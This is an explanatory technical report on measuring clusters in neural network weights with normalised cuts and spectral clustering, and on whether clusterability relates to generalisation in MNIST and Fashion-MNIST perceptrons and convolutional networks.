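# Clusters in neural network weights and generalisation under distribution shift

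## How clusters and generalisation are measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a weight, which sets how strongly one affects the other. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The units and their weighted connections form a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines of different strengths. This graph may split into clusters, which are groups of units connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network.

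Researchers look for clusters mostly so that they can study a trained network one part at a time. They also hope that clusters are linked to better generalisation, which is how well a network does on examples it wasn't trained on. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give adaptability as one reason for modularity in biology and engineering, and add that separate parts are useful when different situations share a sub-problem. If something similar holds for trained networks, a network with clear clusters might do better on data unlike its training data. Testing this requires measuring both how clustered the weights are and how accurate the network's answers are on such data.

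### Perceptrons and their training

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest kind of network. It consists of layers of units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The weights between two adjacent layers form a matrix, with a row for each unit in the earlier layer and a column for each unit in the later one. The standard MLP of Filan and colleagues takes a 28 × 28 pixel image as input and has four hidden layers of 256 units each and ten outputs, for a total of 1,818 units, five weight matrices and just under 400,000 weights.

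The images come from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format. Each dataset has ten classes, 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

Several additions to ordinary training affect clustering. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero while training continues. Filan and colleagues train for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), then prune for another 20, raising the share of zero weights from 50% to 90% and leaving about 40,000 nonzero. They prune because pressure to limit connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biological systems. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step (half of them in these MLPs), which discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set. L1 and L2 regularisation push weights towards zero by adding a penalty proportional to the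 sum of their absolute values (L1) or squares (L2).

### From weights to a score

Filan and colleagues turn an MLP into a graph by making every unit a vertex, including the input pixels and outputs, and joining units in adjacent layers with an edge. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a connection that suppresses a unit counts the same as an equally strong one that excites it. The graph omits biases, as well as any units that pruning has left with no connections.

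The score needs a few definitions. The degree of a unit is the sum of the weights of its edges. The volume of a group $X$, written $\text{vol}(X)$, is the sum of the degrees of its units, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. $W(X,\bar X)$ is the total weight of the edges that run from $X$ to the rest of the network. For a division of the network into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$, the normalised cut, or n-cut, is

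$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group, and a low total means a clusterable network. The division by volume is there for a reason. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, points out that minimising the cut weight alone often just separates one vertex from all the others, which nobody would call a cluster. Dividing by volume makes tiny groups expensive. (She also puts a factor of one half in front of the sum, as some other authors do, so n-cuts from different papers can differ by a factor of two.)

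In a small example network with two layers of two units, A1 and A2 feed B1 and B2. The weights on the matched pairs, A1–B1 and A2–B2, are 0.9, and the two crosswise weights are 0.1, so every unit has degree 1.0. Grouping A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives two groups of volume 2.0. The edges between them have a total weight of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is a tenth of each group's volume, so the n-cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Every other two-way division has a much higher n-cut. Splitting off a single unit gives 1.33, grouping the units crosswise gives 1.8, and separating the layers gives 2.0. If all four weights are 0.5, the degrees stay the same but the lowest two-way n-cut rises to 1.0.

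Filan and colleagues also interpret the score in terms of probability. If we split every edge into two stubs, one at each end, and give each stub the edge's full weight, we can pick one of the $k$ groups uniformly at random, then pick one of its stubs with probability proportional to its weight. The probability that the stub's edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by $k$. In the small network this is 0.2/2, or one in ten.

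With 12 groups, untrained MLPs of the standard size have n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so about 86% of a typical group's edge weight goes to other groups. Trained MLPs mostly have n-cuts between 8 and 10, and even at 8, two thirds of the weight goes to other groups. Clusterability is therefore a matter of degree, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same research, describes the trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

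The n-cut can also be interpreted using a random walk, a result from Meilă and Shi that von Luxburg proves. A walker steps from unit to unit, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight. For two groups, the n-cut is the probability that a walker in the first group leaves it on the next step, plus the same probability for the second group. The theorem assumes that the graph is not bipartite, but an MLP's graph is bipartite because every edge joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one. However, the proof only uses a single step from the walker's long-run distribution, and that calculation also works for an MLP.

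The n-cut stays the same when every weight in a network is doubled, but it depends on the number of groups, $k$, so n-cuts are comparable only at the same $k$. For example, the untrained MLPs that score above 10 with 12 groups score between 2.3 and 2.45 with four.

### Finding the groups

The n-cut scores a given division of the network into groups, but 1,818 units can be divided in far too many ways to try them all. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large graphs. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier problem where a unit's membership of a group can be any real number, then rounds the answer to assign each unit to a group.

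1. Write the edge weights into a square matrix $A$ with a row and a column for every unit, and put the degrees on the diagonal of a second matrix $D$.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}(D-A)$.
3. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a list with one number per unit which the matrix merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected units have similar numbers.
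4. Give each unit $k$ coordinates, namely its entries in those $k$ eigenvectors.
5. Sort the resulting points into $k$ groups with k-means, a standard method that gathers points around $k$ centres, and compute the n-cut of the outcome.

For the small network, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 has the same value at every unit, so it doesn't distinguish groups. The eigenvector for 0.2 is +1 at A1 and B1 and −1 at A2 and B2, so k-means easily recovers the matched pairs. The second eigenvalue is a lower bound on the best two-way n-cut, and in this network the two are equal.

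The rounding can produce a poor division. Von Luxburg warns that the relaxed solution has no guarantee of quality, and describes a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing. The best balanced cut of this graph severs two edges, but a closely related algorithm cuts the ladder lengthwise, severing a number of edges that grows with the size of the graph. A published n-cut is therefore the score of the division the algorithm found, and a better division may exist.

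### Comparison with shuffled networks

A low n-cut does not by itself show that training has arranged the weights into groups. Newman and Girvan (2004) observe in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* that clustering algorithms return some division even for completely random networks. Any unevenness among the weights also helps lower the n-cut. If most weights are zero, some sets of units will be better connected than others even when the nonzero weights are placed at random.

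Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, which is the n-cut alone, from relative clusterability. To measure relative clusterability, they make 50 copies of the trained network and randomly shuffle the entries within each weight matrix. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, including zeros, but in different places. They run the same clustering algorithm on each copy and compare its n-cut with the original's. This also makes the missing guarantee matter less, since the algorithm has the same chance of going wrong on the copies.

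A p-value and a Z-score summarise how the trained network compares with its shuffled copies. The p-value is the probability of an n-cut this low or lower if the trained network were just another random arrangement of its weights. If $b$ of $m$ shuffled copies score as low as the network or lower, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$, because a random arrangement would be equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why it is wrong to use $b/m$, which is zero when every copy scores higher than the network. With 50 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the network gets this value whenever its n-cut is lower than every copy's, however large the gap. The Z-score measures the gap as the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the mean of the copies, and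 it is negative when the network is more clusterable.

The small network does poorly on this test. Its two 0.9s and two 0.1s can be arranged in the matrix in six ways. In two of them (the original and the one with the 0.9s on the crosswise pairs), the strong weights connect separate pairs of units, and the best n-cut is 0.2. In the other four, both 0.9s meet at one unit and another unit has only 0.1s. The best cut then separates that weak unit from the rest, giving an n-cut of about 1.05. A random arrangement therefore does as well as the original a third of the time, and the Z-score is only −1.4. The network is very clusterable in absolute terms, but not unusually so compared with random arrangements of its weights. Chance matches this frequent are not a concern in networks with hundreds of thousands of weights.

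The number of groups also matters. Filan and colleagues chose 12 and checked that choice by repeating the comparison on 40 pruned MLPs, with 320 shuffles each. With four groups, 37 of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. With seven groups all 40 did, with ten groups 39 did, and with two groups none did. A likely reason is that the two-way split of a deep network with the lowest n-cut runs between layers. If the five weight matrices carry equal total weight, a cut through the middle one gives an n-cut of 0.4 however the weights inside each matrix are arranged, so shuffling within a layer cannot change it. The two-way scores of the trained networks, 0.31 to 0.33, are near that value, and so are those of their shuffles. If this explanation is right, the two-way n-cut mostly measures the order of the layers.

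### Newman's modularity

Some of the studies in later sections use a different score, the modularity $Q$, which Newman and Girvan introduced for graphs with unweighted edges. Newman's *Analysis of weighted networks* shows that the same formula works when edges have weights. $Q$ is the fraction of edge weight that falls inside groups, minus the fraction expected if the edges connected units at random while every unit kept its degree. The expected fraction is the sum of the squares of each group's share of the total volume.

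In the small network, the matched pairs contain 1.8 of the total edge weight of 2.0, a fraction of 0.9. Each group has half the volume, so the expected fraction is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and $Q$ is 0.4. With all four weights at 0.5, $Q$ is zero. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity*, $Q$ approaches $1-1/k$ for $k$ equal groups with no connections between them, so two groups can reach at most 0.5. Newman treats values of about 0.3 and above as a sign of a good division. However, his examples are social and word networks, and there is no particular reason the same threshold should suit perceptrons.

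When all groups have the same volume, $Q$ equals $1-(\text{n-cut}+1)/k$, and the two scores rank divisions identically. The rankings can differ when the volumes are unequal. The scores also use different random baselines. $Q$ has a built-in baseline that preserves every unit's degree, while the baseline for n-cut shuffles the weight matrix, which keeps the same weights but changes the degrees. A network could therefore look modular against one baseline but not the other.

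### Other things called clusters

Writers on neural networks also use "clusters" to mean weight values that bunch around a few numbers, regardless of which units the weights connect. The small network's weights bunch around 0.9 and 0.1 in all six of its arrangements, but the best n-cut is 0.2 in some and 1.05 in others. Bunching of values is therefore very weak evidence of whether the units form groups.

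A cluster can also be a group of whole networks. A network with 400,000 weights is a single point in a space of 400,000 dimensions, and networks from different training runs may gather in different regions of that space. Again, the distance between two networks doesn't show whether their units are grouped similarly. The original small network is 1.6 away from the crosswise arrangement, which has the same n-cut, but 1.13 away from the arrangements with an n-cut of 1.05. A later section covers clusters of whole networks. Elsewhere in this report, a cluster is a group of units inside one network.

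### Two gaps, and what the n-cut cannot register

One measure of generalisation is the in-distribution gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on unseen data from the same distribution, meaning data from the same source and gathered in the same way. In Filan and colleagues, one set of Fashion-MNIST perceptrons trained without regularisation or pruning averaged 93.9% on the training images and 89.1% on the test images, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. With dropout, the averages were 86.2% and 87.2%, so the gap was negative, probably because training accuracy was measured with half the units switched off. In-distribution gaps with and without dropout are therefore not quite comparable.

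The ID–OOD gap (in-distribution against out-of-distribution) is accuracy on ordinary test data minus accuracy on data from a different distribution. For example, using invented numbers, a perceptron that correctly classifies 98% of ordinary MNIST test digits and 70% of the same digits with added noise has an ID–OOD gap of 28 percentage points. The same perceptron could have an in-distribution gap of zero. A network that is poor on both kinds of data can also have a small ID–OOD gap, so both accuracies need to be reported with the gap.

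The n-cut depends only on the weights. Filan and colleagues state that their definition "refers only to the learned weights" and leaves out the data and the units' activity. Replacing a trained MLP's clean test digits with noisy ones may make its accuracy collapse, but its n-cut stays the same. A shift in the test data therefore cannot change the weight clusters of a fixed network.

Training data can affect the n-cut, because training on different images produces different weights. Researchers can use test data in two ways. They can record which units respond together, or remove a group of units and see which answers go wrong. These measures provide evidence about functional specialisation, the degree to which a group does a distinct part of the task, and they can change with the images even though the weights do not. Researchers can also measure the n-cut of many trained networks, test each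 network on shifted data, and see whether the more clusterable ones lose less accuracy. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison with MNIST perceptrons.

Comparing networks' n-cuts with their accuracy on shifted data could at best reveal a statistical tendency. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Filan and colleagues note that such rescalings can lower the n-cut without actually making the network more modular. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every possible image, shifted or not, and still have different n-cuts. Differences in training can also confound the comparison. If dropout made one network more clusterable, for example, it may also have changed accuracy on shifted data for reasons unrelated to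 clusters, and the comparison would have to hold the training method fixed to tell the difference.

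## Perceptrons trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

In their main experiment, Filan and colleagues trained 40 MLPs of the standard size, half on MNIST and half on Fashion-MNIST. For each dataset, five networks had no regularisation, five had dropout, five had L1 regularisation and five had L2. The L1 and L2 penalties had a weight of 0.00005. They measured each network's n-cut just before pruning and at the end of training, using 12 groups and 50 shuffles.

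They trained the networks with Adam, a common algorithm that adapts the size of its steps to each weight, at a learning rate of 0.001 and in batches of 128 images. During the pruning stage, the share of zero weights rises along a cubic curve. If $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the schedule to 1 at its end, the share is

$$s(t)=0.9-0.4\,(1-t)^3.$$

This reaches 85% halfway through, so most of the cutting happens early and the remaining weights have time to adjust. With each of the four training methods, the networks correctly classified about 98% of test images from MNIST and 87–89% from Fashion-MNIST.

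### How strong the clusters are

Dividing these n-cuts by 12 gives the share of a typical group's edge weight that leads out of it. The shares below are for the MNIST networks without L1 or L2 regularisation.

| Network | N-cut, 12 groups | Edge weight leaving a group |
|---|---|---|
| Units assigned to 12 equal groups at random | 11.0 | 92% |
| Untrained | 10.2–10.4 | 85–87% |
| Trained | 10.02 | 84% |
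| Trained and pruned | 8.88 | 74% |
| Trained and pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 70% |

The first row is calculated by assuming that units are assigned at random to groups of equal volume, which gives an edge an 11 in 12 chance of leading to another group. Spectral clustering lowers this share slightly even in an untrained network, and training alone lowers it by only a couple of percentage points more. Pruning and dropout have a larger effect, but even in the most clusterable of these networks, 70% of a group's edge weight goes to other groups. The clusters could not be expected to work separately if such a network were cut along their boundaries. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the clusters that spectral clustering finds in pre-trained models as "highly enmeshed".

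The comparison with shuffled networks looks more impressive. Filan and colleagues report it in most detail for pruned networks, in their check on the number of groups, which used ten networks per condition. The table below gives the results for ten groups, the setting closest to the usual 12. The last column adds the in-distribution gap, which the paper doesn't include.

| Images | Dropout | N-cut, 10 groups | Mean of shuffles | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
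|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7.14 | 7.40 | 10 of 10 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 1.6 |
| MNIST | Yes | 6.69 | 7.42 | 10 of 10 | 96.7% | 97.9% | −1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 6.98 | 7.26 | 9 of 10 | 98.3% | 89.3% | 9.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 6.46 | 7.34 | 10 of 10 | 86.3% | 86.9% | −0.6 |

In 39 of the 40 networks, the arrangement of the weights is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is small. An average MNIST network without dropout is about seven standard deviations below its shuffles, yet the share of edge weight leaving a group only falls from 74% to 71%. The standard deviation among shuffles is tiny (about 0.04) because shuffling tens of thousands of weights averages out nearly all of the randomness. A large Z-score therefore shows that the clusters are real, but it is a poor measure of how strong they are.

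Dropout makes a bigger difference. On MNIST it lowers the share leaving a group to 67%, while the shuffles stay at 74%. The shuffles contain the same weights, so almost all of dropout's effect must come from where those weights are. This effect is hard to predict from how dropout works. Dropout favours networks that have several copies of each computation in different places, which might make them less clustered, but copies that barely interact would themselves count as clusters.

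The advantage over shuffles disappears with only two groups. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of groups that isn't too small or too close to the number of units.

### Whether pruning is enough to explain the clusters

One possible objection is that the low n-cuts of pruned MLPs reveal nothing about what the networks have learned. Pruning removes nine tenths of the weights, and a graph with few edges seems easier to cut than one with many, so pruning would create clusters almost by definition.

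Daniel Filan has replied that sparse graphs need not be clusterable, and gives expander graphs as an example. An expander is a sparse graph with no good place to cut it. If every vertex has 50 edges of equal weight, the best expanders have no eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian between 0 and $1-2\sqrt{49}/50=0.72$. The sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the n-cut for $k$ groups, so with 12 groups the n-cut is at least $11\times0.72\approx7.9$. About two thirds of a typical group's edge weight must therefore leave the group, however many vertices the graph has. A hidden unit in the middle of a pruned MLP has about 51 edges on average, so these expanders are about as sparse as the pruned networks.

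This shows that pruning need not produce strong clusters. The trained networks' n-cuts of 8.88 and 8.35 are also above this bound, so this doesn't show that they are more clustered than sparsity alone would make them. Filan also concedes that expanders aren't arranged in layers like a neural network.

His second reply, that the pruned networks are more clusterable than random networks with equally many zeros, is stronger. Each shuffled copy of a pruned MLP is just as sparse as the original, so sparsity cannot explain why the original has a lower n-cut. But the objection is partly right about absolute clusterability. Pruning lowered the n-cut of MLPs that had failed to learn random labels from about 10.3 to 9.3, which was no lower than that of their shuffled copies. It lowered the n-cut of the MNIST networks without dropout by 1.14, from 10.02 to 8.88, and sparsity alone probably accounts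 for most of this.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether the clusters come from which connections survive pruning or from how strong those connections are. For a few representative networks, they shuffled only the nonzero weights in each matrix, which keeps every connection in place but randomises its strength. These copies had lower n-cuts than copies with all entries shuffled, which suggests that pruning tends to remove the weights that run between clusters. The trained networks had lower n-cuts still, so the strengths matter as well. Keeping the connections in place lowered the n-cut especially sharply in the networks trained with dropout, so much of their structure is in which weights are zero.

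### L1 and L2 regularisation

L1 and L2 regularisation, which also push weights towards zero, both lower the n-cut before pruning. After pruning they don't, and they make the networks less clusterable relative to their shuffles. In one set of pruned L1 networks, the average n-cut was 10.06, close to that of an untrained network, but randomly shuffling the weights lowered the average to 2.72, making the networks look far more clustered.

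A likely explanation is that L1 leaves a few strong weights and many close to zero. In the trained network, the strong weights have to form paths from the pixels to the outputs, so they meet at the same units and make up a single core that is hard to divide. Shuffling scatters them, so some join two units that have no other strong connection, and such a pair is an almost perfect cluster. For example, suppose a weight of 1 joins two units, and each of them also has 50 connections of 0.001. The connections leaving the pair have a total weight of 0.1, which is less than 5% of the pair's volume of 2.1. If most of the 12 groups are small pieces of this kind, the shuffled copies would have low n-cuts because shuffling has broken them into fragments that could not classify anything. The comparison would then be weak evidence about whether the trained network has useful parts.

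L2 regularisation caused a related problem in the trained networks themselves. Occasionally the n-cut of an L2 network was close to zero, seemingly because small groups of units had become almost disconnected from the rest. Dividing by volume normally gives small groups a high n-cut, but not when the weight leaving the group is small even compared with the group's volume. Filan and colleagues judged that these scores did not reflect the bulk of the network, and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. That judgement is reasonable, but it means they chose which L2 networks to keep by looking at the quantity they were measuring, so the averages for L2 deserve less trust than the others.

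The effect of L1 also varies with the task. The researchers trained MLPs with the same hidden layers to compute 512 polynomials of two input numbers. The pruned L1 networks had an average n-cut of 6.67, compared with 8.47 for their shuffles, and all five had lower n-cuts than every shuffle. They were the most clusterable networks trained on that task, but their average test error was 0.192, compared with 0.024 for pruned networks without regularisation, whose n-cut was 8.01. Pruning slightly raised the n-cut of the L2 networks, from 8.12 to 8.44. These results suggest that a penalty on the weights doesn't reliably predict whether a network will have clusters.

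### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and the output of one filter over the whole image is called a channel. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as a unit in the graph. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the part of the filter that connects them. The graph leaves out the input and the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

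The first of these networks had three convolutional layers with 64 channels each, and reached about 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 90–92% on Fashion-MNIST. In these networks, pruning did not increase clusterability relative to shuffles. L1 lowered the n-cut, but not relative to the shuffles. Before pruning, L2 lowered the n-cut both in absolute terms and relative to the shuffles, but after pruning the L2 networks were not reliably more clusterable than untrained ones. So the effect of pruning in MLPs does not carry over even to another small network trained on the same images.

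The researchers then trained a version of VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Untrained copies already had n-cuts of 8.45 to 8.63, about the same as a trained and pruned MLP, because a deep network can be split into groups of neighbouring layers, with only the edges at the ends of each group leading out of it. N-cuts from different architectures are therefore not comparable, even with the same number of groups. The trained VGGs were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffles. The exceptions used both pruning and dropout, with or without L2.

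Filan and colleagues also measured six networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs: two VGGs, three ResNets and Inception-V3. Each was more clusterable than its 100 shuffles, and the difference was clearest for the ResNets. This is some evidence that clusters appear in networks of practical size without any pruning. But the weights came from a public software package, so the researchers could not vary the training to find out what had produced the clusters. They also had to restart k-means 100 times instead of the usual ten because the clustering was less stable in large networks.

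### Later work on the same question

No other group appears to have repeated the n-cut measurements on MNIST perceptrons since 2021. Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), presents the same experiments with the same figures. He ends the chapter by noting that the work has "yet to demonstrate any functional relevance" of clusterability, which he takes up separately.

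The nearest thing to an independent check comes from Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), who trained 249 perceptrons on MNIST with a range of settings in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while penalties on the weights had more modest effects. Dropout also has the largest effect on arrangement in the n-cut experiments, which is encouraging. However, Lange and colleagues group the units of each hidden layer by how similarly they function, and score the groups with a version of Newman's $Q$. Because the two studies measure different things, their agreement about dropout would be weak evidence for any particular n-cut.

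Pruning can also give much cleaner clusters when the task has clearly separate parts. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) trained networks to classify two MNIST digits at once and, using pruning and network analysis, found two completely separable modules in 33 of 36 trials. Classifying a single digit has no such obvious division, which may partly explain why the clusters in an MLP trained on that task are so weak.

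### N-cut and the in-distribution gap

The published averages don't show a consistent relationship between n-cut and in-distribution gap. If clusters helped a network to generalise, we would expect networks with lower n-cuts to have smaller gaps. In the five Fashion-MNIST networks trained without regularisation, pruning lowered the n-cut from 9.88 to 8.69, but the gap rose from 4.8 to 8.9 points. Dropout lowered both the n-cut and the gap. The pruned Fashion-MNIST networks also have lower n-cuts than the MNIST networks but larger gaps, with and without dropout.

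The gap between training and test accuracy probably grew under pruning because the networks were trained for longer. Filan and colleagues measured the same networks before and after the pruning stage, which consists of 20 further epochs on the same images. On Fashion-MNIST, training accuracy rose from 93.9% to about 98% during this stage, while test accuracy stayed close to 89%. These results are therefore not good evidence that the clusters widened the gap or kept test accuracy steady.

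Some smaller perceptrons support this reading. These had three hidden layers of 64 units, and the researchers trained them on MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Pruning lowered their average n-cut from 10.02 to 7.11, a much bigger fall than in the standard MLPs. But with so few units, the pruned networks could not fit the training images as well as before, and training accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.0%. Test accuracy fell from 95.7% to 93.4%, so the gap barely changed, from −0.2 to −0.4 points. In both cases the gap depends on how well the network fits its training set, and the n-cut falls regardless. (These small networks are also less clusterable relative to their shuffles: only four of the ten pruned ones had a lower n-cut than all 50.)

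A further problem with the dropout gaps, as mentioned earlier, is that the training accuracies probably come from networks with half their hidden units switched off. Filan and colleagues don't confirm this, but they used the Keras library, which by default reports training accuracy averaged over the epoch, with dropout on. Averaging also lowers training accuracy slightly, because the network is less trained during the earlier batches. This could explain the small negative gaps in the 7 × 7 experiment, where the published description mentions no dropout. The true gaps with dropout are therefore likely to be larger than the table suggests, but we don't know by how much.

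Test accuracy doesn't have this problem, and it doesn't support the idea that more clusterable perceptrons generalise better. Among the pruned networks, dropout increased clusterability but lowered test accuracy from 98.4% to 97.9% on MNIST and from 89.3% to 86.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Dropout changes much else about a network, so this doesn't show that clusters reduce accuracy. Filan associates clusterability with lower error on the training set, which is different from accuracy on new images.

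These comparisons are all between averages for different training methods. Comparing networks trained in the same way would be a better test, but their n-cuts are nearly identical. The ten pruned MNIST networks without dropout, for example, have an average n-cut of 7.14 with a standard deviation of 0.04. With only ten networks and so little variation, a link between n-cut and the gap would be undetectable unless it were extremely strong. The test images also all come from the same distribution as the training images, so the ID–OOD gap of these perceptrons remains unknown.

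## Changing the training data: random labels, composite images and mixtures

The perceptrons in the previous section had in-distribution gaps of less than ten points, so any link with n-cut would be hard to detect. Changing the training data produces gaps from zero to about 90 points. Filan and colleagues did this in several experiments, mainly to find out why clusters form. Unless noted otherwise, they used the standard MLP, 12 groups and 50 shuffles. When they measured test accuracy, they used data from the same distribution as the training data, so these experiments provide evidence about the in-distribution gap but not about accuracy under distribution shift.

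### Random images with random labels

Clusters might form in any network whose weights are updated enough times, whatever the data, or only in networks that learn to give correct answers. To test which explanation is right, Filan and colleagues generated 28 × 28 images with independent random pixel values and gave each image a random label from 0 to 9. The images contain no information about their labels, so a network can only get the labels right by memorising them.

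With 60,000 of these images and the usual training schedule, the networks' training accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing, and pruning lowered their n-cuts only to the level of their shuffles. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 20 made no difference. The researchers then made memorisation easier by using only 3,000 images, keeping them in the same order in every epoch, and training for 100 epochs before pruning and another 100 during it. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised every label, and each had a lower n-cut than any of its shuffles.

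| Training data | Training accuracy | N-cut before pruning | N-cut after pruning | Mean of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 random images | 10.1% | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 random images, 1,000 epochs | 10.1% | 10.27 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 random images | 100.0% | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000 random images, with dropout | 21.3% | 10.22 | 8.82 | 8.98 | 6 of 10 |
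| MNIST | 100.0% | 10.02 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |

The number of weight updates can't explain this result. With batches of 128 images, the memorising networks received about 4,800 updates. The networks trained for 1,000 epochs received about 469,000 and were still no more clusterable than their shuffles.

These experiments also differ in the number and order of the images, but the dropout networks allow a closer comparison. They had the same 3,000 images and the same schedule, most of them failed to memorise the labels, and only six of the ten beat all their shuffles. Since dropout makes MNIST perceptrons more clusterable, its effect seems to depend on whether the network can still learn. This isn't a clean test either, though. An average training accuracy of 21% is what we would get if one network had memorised everything and nine were guessing, which is hard to square with six clusterable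 networks unless partial memorisation is enough. (The true accuracy may be higher, because dropout was probably still on during the measurement.)

The earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, has results for four groups and 320 shuffles. The memorising networks again had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, but the results of long training were less clear. Of the networks trained for 1,000 epochs, one of ten without dropout and three of ten with it had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, although their accuracy was no better than chance. By chance, only about one network in 320 would do so, so very long training may sometimes produce slight clustering without any learning.

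### What memorisation says about the gap

A network that has memorised random labels cannot generalise, because the label of a new image is independent of its pixels and any classifier will be right 10% of the time on average. The memorising networks therefore have an in-distribution gap of 90 points, while the MNIST networks have a gap of 1.6. Yet their n-cuts are nearly the same, at 8.75 and 8.88. The memorising networks are also slightly more clusterable relative to their shuffles, with n-cuts 0.41 below them, compared with 0.30 for MNIST. You couldn't tell from these scores which networks had learned to recognise digits.

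This shows that clusterability isn't a sufficient sign of generalisation, though networks trained on a learnable task might still do better when they are more clusterable. Clusters don't seem to be necessary for generalisation either. The pruned MNIST networks with L1 regularisation were far less clusterable than their shuffles, but had a test accuracy of 98.1% and the same gap of 1.6 points.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, however, also trained perceptrons on CIFAR-10 photographs, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels and converted to greyscale, and found more clustering where the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller. Without dropout, the gap was 23.5 points, and only two of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles when divided into ten groups. With dropout, the gap was 0.5 points and all ten networks did. The gap shrank mostly because training accuracy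 fell from 65.0% to 42.7%, while test accuracy rose only from 41.5% to 42.2%, so this is weak evidence that clusters go with better generalisation.

A network's outputs on unseen images can distinguish memorisation from generalisation where the n-cut can't. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained sets of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with each network starting from different random weights. When the labels were correct, the 20 networks gave similar answers on both training and test images. When the labels or the pixels were random, the networks came to agree on the training images but disagreed increasingly on unseen images as each became more confident. Measuring this disagreement requires several networks and some new images, which don't need labels.

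Attri and Guth also provide evidence that a memorising network doesn't just store its examples one by one. If it did, the number of times it has to see an example before memorising it shouldn't depend on how many other examples there are. In fact, the number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy falls as the dataset grows, and closely follows

$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n},$$

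where $n$ is the number of images. For random labels, $a$ is 34.7 and $b$ is about 75,000, which gives 59 passes for 3,125 images but only 36 for 50,000. Learning some arbitrary labels therefore seems to help with learning others. This makes it less surprising that memorisation leaves some organisation in the weights, but the mechanism is unknown, and Attri and Guth did not look for clusters.

### Two images in one

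Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things independently, so they built datasets to encourage this. Each image contains two MNIST digits side by side, narrowed to keep the image at 28 × 28 pixels. In the different-class version, the digits are random and the label is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 next to an 8 has the label 5. A network could use some units for the left digit and others for the right, and combine the results near the output. In the same-class version, used as a control, both digits belong to one class, which is the label. The researchers made the same two versions from Fashion-MNIST, using that dataset's class numbers.

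The table gives the averages for five pruned networks per dataset. The gaps are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Images | Version | N-cut | Mean of shuffles | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Same class | 8.92 | 9.04 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| MNIST | Different classes | 8.46 | 9.18 | 100.0% | 94.0% | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Same class | 8.45 | 8.80 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 5.0 |
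| Fashion-MNIST | Different classes | 8.64 | 9.05 | 89.9% | 72.4% | 17.5 |

The MNIST results fit the hypothesis well. The different-class networks are 0.72 below their shuffles, while the same-class networks are only 0.11 below theirs. But the more clusterable networks also have a gap twelve times as large.

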